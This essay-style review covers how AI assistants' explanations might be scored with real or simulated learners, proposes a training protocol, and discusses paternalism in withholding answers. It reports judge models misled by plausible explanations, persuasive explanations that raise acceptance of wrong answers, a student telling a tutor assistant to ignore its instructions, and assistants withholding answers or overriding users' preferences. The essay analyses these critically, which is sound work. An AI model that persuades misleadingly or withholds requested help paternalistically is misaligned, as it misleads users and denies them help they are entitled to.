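It is expensive to keep recruiting new novices, so developers may want to use a language model in their place. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings with those of 321 Japanese high school students, who together gave 4,478 evaluations of feedback on their biology answers. When the models saw none of a student's other ratings, many models' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.1 with that student's. With six examples from the same student, the best model reached 0.48.

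Average ratings were easier to predict. When GPT-5 had no information about the students, its average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with theirs across types of feedback and rating criteria. But the models overrated feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols, so training on their ratings could make explanations more technical than students want. Even a model that predicted students' ratings perfectly would reproduce only their opinions, which are a poor guide to what they learn.

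A model that plays someone taking a test can often answer correctly without reading the material. Soós and colleagues found that a model told to answer as a reader was far too accurate and never answered "I do not know". Giving it a personality made little difference. Its results were closer to those of humans when it had to write down a short memory of the article, answer from that alone, and assign a probability to every option, including "I do not know". Even then, it got too many answers right before reading the article.

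*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) ran into the same problem when it studied reliance on AI advice using models in place of people. In one of its two tasks, the models were so accurate on their own that explanations could not help much.

Models that act as judges can also be persuaded. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* reports that such explanations misled judges that could see the image each question was about.

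Shu and colleagues' program avoids some of these problems because it was trained on thousands of real decisions and doesn't have to role-play. But other models wrote the explanations in its training data. As training changes the assistant's explanations, they may become unlike any that people have judged, and the program's predictions may become unreliable. The developer therefore has to keep collecting people's decisions on the newest explanations.

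### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of these schemes.

1. The assistant answers and explains questions to which experts know the answers. The developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and all the mistakes are the assistant's own.
2. Experts mark each answer as right or wrong and look for false statements in the explanation, including rules that work only in some cases.
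3. Novices who resemble the intended users, and who have failed a short test on the topic, accept or reject each answer. They earn more for correct judgments.
4. The text disappears, and the novices solve a new problem by a writer who has not seen the explanation. Some of them solve another a week later. Everyone then learns the right answers.
5. The developer trains a model to predict the novices' decisions and test results, uses its predictions to score most texts during training, and regularly checks them against new groups of novices.
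6. Before release, a randomised trial compares the new assistant with the old one and with answers that have no explanation.

If the answer is right and the explanation contains nothing false, the score is the share of novices who accept the answer plus how much better readers do on a test than people who read no explanation. Otherwise, the score is minus the share of novices who accept the answer. A wrong answer can never score above zero, but it scores closer to zero if readers can see that it is wrong. The assistant therefore has an incentive to answer correctly and, when it can't, to make the mistake visible.

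With the invented figures for the coat, text B averages 30 points, text B with the confident sentence 19.5, an answer without explanation 5, and text A 4.5. The scored answers must again include equal numbers of right and wrong ones, because if 95 percent were right, adding the confident sentence would raise text B's average from 84 points to 89.

The fifth step has the best support, because Shu and colleagues improved real decisions by training on predicted ones, and Soós and colleagues' calibrated reader selected articles that taught people more. The experts' check resembles the pass-or-fail conditions in EDUARDO, which roughly halved how often solutions were handed over, though that test used a simulated student and a language model as judge. Liang and colleagues' results support scoring advice by its outcome instead of by first impressions.

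The main gap in the evidence is in the fourth step, because none of these studies trained a model on how well real people solved new problems, either immediately or a week later. Giving acceptance and test results equal weight is also a guess. To detect a five-point difference between any two of its three versions, the final trial would need about 4,700 people if each answered one question, or about 1,300 if each answered ten.

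## Should an assistant teach someone who only wants the answer?

The proposed protocol rewards an assistant for improving its readers' test results, whether or not they want to learn, and many don't. A shopper who asks for her total discount on a coat may care little about how percentages work. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, users ask the assistant to do something, such as draft a text, make a plan or write a program, in 40 percent of messages. Another 49 percent fall under "Asking", which covers both people who want to understand a subject and people who want one fact.

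Withholding an answer so that someone learns can be paternalistic, overriding her wishes for her own good. A shopper who asks an assistant to work out a discount can skip a lesson that comes after the answer. But if the assistant won't tell her the discount until she has tried the sum, it is deciding how she spends her time. The benefit of learning is a weak reason to do that to an adult who hasn't asked for a tutor.

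### The argument from accuracy

Teaching can also lead to worse decisions. With the invented figures for the coat, text A beats text B when the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, and accepting every answer does better still. The table shows the mistakes that produce those results over 2,000 questions, 1,900 of which the assistant answers correctly.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
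|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 760 | 50 | 59.5% |
| Text B (teaches) | 475 | 30 | 74.75% |
| Text A (persuades) | 380 | 72 | 77.4% |
| Accepting every answer | 0 | 100 | 95% |

On these figures, a developer who wants to help people with the decision in front of them should encourage them to trust the assistant.

The count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, though. Compared with readers of text B, readers of text A reject 95 fewer right answers but accept 42 more wrong ones. Text B is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 95 / 42, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It is better than accepting every answer only if that ratio is above 475 / 70, or about 6.8. A shopper might reasonably trust the assistant about a discount, since a mistake would mean an awkward moment at the till. But a wrong dose of medicine could easily be more than seven times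 as harmful as an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

### How far the replies go

An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time on average can do much worse on some questions. For example, it might be right 99 percent of the time on nine tenths of questions and 59 percent of the time on the harder tenth. If people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, readers of text A decide correctly on 59 percent of the harder questions and readers of text B on 73 percent.

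This doesn't change the overall result, because text A's small advantage on the many easy questions still outweighs its large disadvantage on the few hard ones. But it gives the assistant a reason to explain more where it is less reliable. Those may also be the questions on which users are worst at spotting mistakes, even with a good explanation. If readers of text B accepted 60 percent of the wrong answers on the hard questions instead of 30, their lead would shrink from 14 points to 2, and a patient asking such a question would need to see a doctor more than she would need an explanation.

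Skill is also useful beyond the present decision. Of every 100 people who read text B, 15 more can solve a new problem alone than if they had read no explanation. If the text takes an extra 30 seconds to read, those 100 people spend 50 minutes in total, or a little over three minutes for each additional person who learns the method. That time is well spent for someone who will use percentages for years, but wasted for someone who will always have an assistant at hand and is happy to use it.

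The value of skill is therefore a strong reason to teach students and trainees, who are there to learn to do the work. It is also a strong reason to teach anyone who has to supervise an assistant's work, since the programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial did worst on questions about finding errors. For an adult with a one-off question, the strength of this reason depends on what she wants to be able to do.

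The remaining reply is that people who can't check answers won't notice if the assistant gets worse. If an update lowered its accuracy from 95 to 80 percent, correct decisions would fall from 77.4 to 69.6 percent with text A, but only from 74.75 to 74 percent with text B. Readers of text A would also get little warning, because the share of answers they accept would fall only from 79.6 to 78.4 percent. For readers of text B it would fall from 72.75 to 66 percent, and they might notice they were rejecting more answers and wonder why.

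Developers and outside testers can detect such a fall much better than a shopper can, and a few users who check and report mistakes can protect many who don't. But no tester knows the terms of the shopper's voucher. This argument supports putting something checkable in every answer, without requiring every user to work through it.

None of this justifies text A, even for people who don't want a lesson. The assistant could answer, "Your total discount is 40 percent, provided the voucher applies to the reduced price." That is quicker to read than either text, and the shopper can see what to check. If the developer wants her to trust the assistant more, it can give her a good reason by publishing how often the assistant gets such questions right.

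### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a statement of how they should behave. It says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it is bad for them.

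Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because a single message often doesn't show the assistant or a rater what its sender would endorse on reflection. A developer could find out by asking users a month later whether they wished they had learned to do the task themselves, and comparing their answers with what the assistant had assumed.

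OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), instead tells the assistant to assume by default that users' long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". In most situations, the assistant should still simply help with the task. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, it should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision. This instruction is a guideline, OpenAI's lowest level of authority, so context alone can override it.

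One of OpenAI's own examples goes further. A user who has said that saving for a home is a top priority asks for help with a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. OpenAI approves a reply that holds off on drafting the letter and suggests other paths, and it marks a reply that simply supplies the letter as a violation. The assistant could have raised the concern without withholding anything by writing the letter and mentioning the savings goal above it.

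OpenAI is stricter about persuasion. The assistant must not steer users towards its own agenda, for instance by hiding relevant facts. By default, it also must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Text A leaves out the voucher's terms, so it is at least in tension with that rule, whether or not the shopper wants to learn.

OpenAI prefers replies that give a direct answer first and then, where appropriate, the reasons. When a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, an estimate without an explanation counts as a violation. These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that removed guidance for models that predate reasoning, which may have affected the passage on order. None of the main changes OpenAI lists concerns learning.

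Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Modes for people who want to learn

Developers also let users choose whether to be taught. ChatGPT has a study mode, Claude a learning mode and Gemini a mode called Guided Learning, all introduced in 2025. In these modes, the assistant relies more on questions and hints and is slower to give the full solution. This largely avoids the charge of paternalism, because a student who turns the mode on has asked the assistant to hold back. But these modes mostly reach people who have already decided to learn, because users have to turn them on.

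Figures on who uses these modes, and for how long, are hard to find. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test what they know, such as by asking for more practice. In the United States, messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these involve study mode. We also can't use these figures to calculate the share of students who practise, because the practice figure counts conversations worldwide and the homework figures count messages in the United States.

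Many people use ChatGPT to practise, but many others use it to get work done. When OpenAI surveyed 1,200 students aged 18 to 24, 49 percent said they used AI tools to start papers or projects and 48 percent to summarise long texts. In the Maryland trial, most students with access to the assistant never opened it, which is a further reason to expect low use of optional modes.

### Whether assistants respect a stated preference

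Letting people choose helps only if the assistant then does what they ask. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 20 assistants 806 tasks in six areas, including mathematics tutoring, coding and travel planning. A language model played each user from a description of that user's preferences, which the assistant could learn only from the conversation. A second model then judged whether the assistant had met each preference the user had expressed, giving half credit for those it had partly met.

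In mathematics, when students wanted to see a demonstration first, the assistants met that preference 86.6 percent of the time, counting half credits. When students wanted hints first, the figure was 75.3 percent. All 20 assistants did better with the students who wanted demonstrations. The gap was still 11.3 points on problems where every conversation reached a correct conclusion, so mathematical mistakes don't explain it. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna nearly gave away the solution to a student who wanted hints, setting up the whole sum and leaving only the final evaluation.

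These results suggest that assistants still tend to tell students too much, even when students ask them not to. But hints may be harder to provide, because a single message that reveals too much can spoil the exercise, while a student who wants a demonstration may need only one good one. The two groups of simulated students also differed in other ways, and real students might repeat their request more firmly. Deng and colleagues measured whether students got the kind of help they wanted, not whether they learned.

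Assistants can also do a poor job for people who want less explanation. In travel planning, they met 63.9 percent of the preferences of simulated users who wanted a brief recommendation and a chance to respond, compared with 97.7 percent for sceptical users who wanted to compare options. The assistants were better at supplying comparisons than at being brief. If real users have the same experience, students who want a hint and travellers who want one hotel will often get a long, complete answer.

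### Two requests, three policies

An assistant that doesn't know whether someone wants to learn can ask, infer it from the context, or answer and then offer a lesson. The best choice depends on the request. For example, one user might want a script that renames her holiday photos by the date she took them. Another might paste in, "Question 4. A coat costs 84 euros after a 30 percent reduction. Find the original price. Show your working."

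| Policy | Photo script | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Delays everyone, though few want a lesson | Gives the student a choice, but she may pick the quick answer |
| Infer from context | Usually right, but misses a trainee who doesn't mention it | Usually right, but may take a parent for a student |
| Answer, then offer a lesson | Gives the script at once and a lesson to anyone who wants one | Gives away the answer before the student has tried |

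For the script, it is best to answer first. If one user in ten wants to learn how the script works, asking first interrupts the nine who don't. OpenAI tells the assistant to attempt most requests straight away and mention what further information would help. The assistant can provide the script, suggest trying it on a copy of the folder, and offer to explain it. The user can then check the result by looking at the file names, without learning to program.

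If the user does want the explanation, a working script doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct. Deng and colleagues found at least one preference partly or wholly unmet in 43.8 percent of the conversations in which the program passed its tests. In one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and worked through an example to the right number, but wrongly explained what one subtraction did. That mistake would mislead a learner, though it wouldn't affect someone who only wanted the program. An assistant that offers lessons therefore has to check them separately from the code.

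Answering first is a poor policy for Question 4, because a lesson offered afterwards comes too late for the student to try the problem herself. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people clearly learned from the AI's explanation only when it came without a recommendation. Asking the student which she wants is better, but what she wants at that moment may differ from what she would endorse on reflection. If she is tired, she may choose the answer and regret it before the exam.

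The number and the instruction to show working suggest homework, though a parent checking a child's work or a teacher preparing an answer sheet could paste in the same text. Giving a parent only a hint is easier to correct than giving a student the solution, because the parent can get the solution one message later, while the student can no longer try the problem without having seen it. So when the signs of homework are strong, the assistant should start with a hint or solve a similar problem in full, and add that it will give the whole solution if asked.

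Offering the solution on request keeps a policy of giving hints from being paternalistic, since the user still decides. It also limits what the policy can achieve, because students who only want to finish will ask for the solution. The hint will mainly help those who were undecided.

A school can reasonably be stricter. In another of OpenAI's examples, a tutoring business has told its assistant not to give ninth-graders full solutions. A student tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to work through the problem together and asks how to turn the description into an equation. The student is a minor using a service meant to teach algebra, so holding back is easier to justify than with an adult shopper. But the student can paste the question into a general assistant, so the school also needs to test what students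 can do without one.
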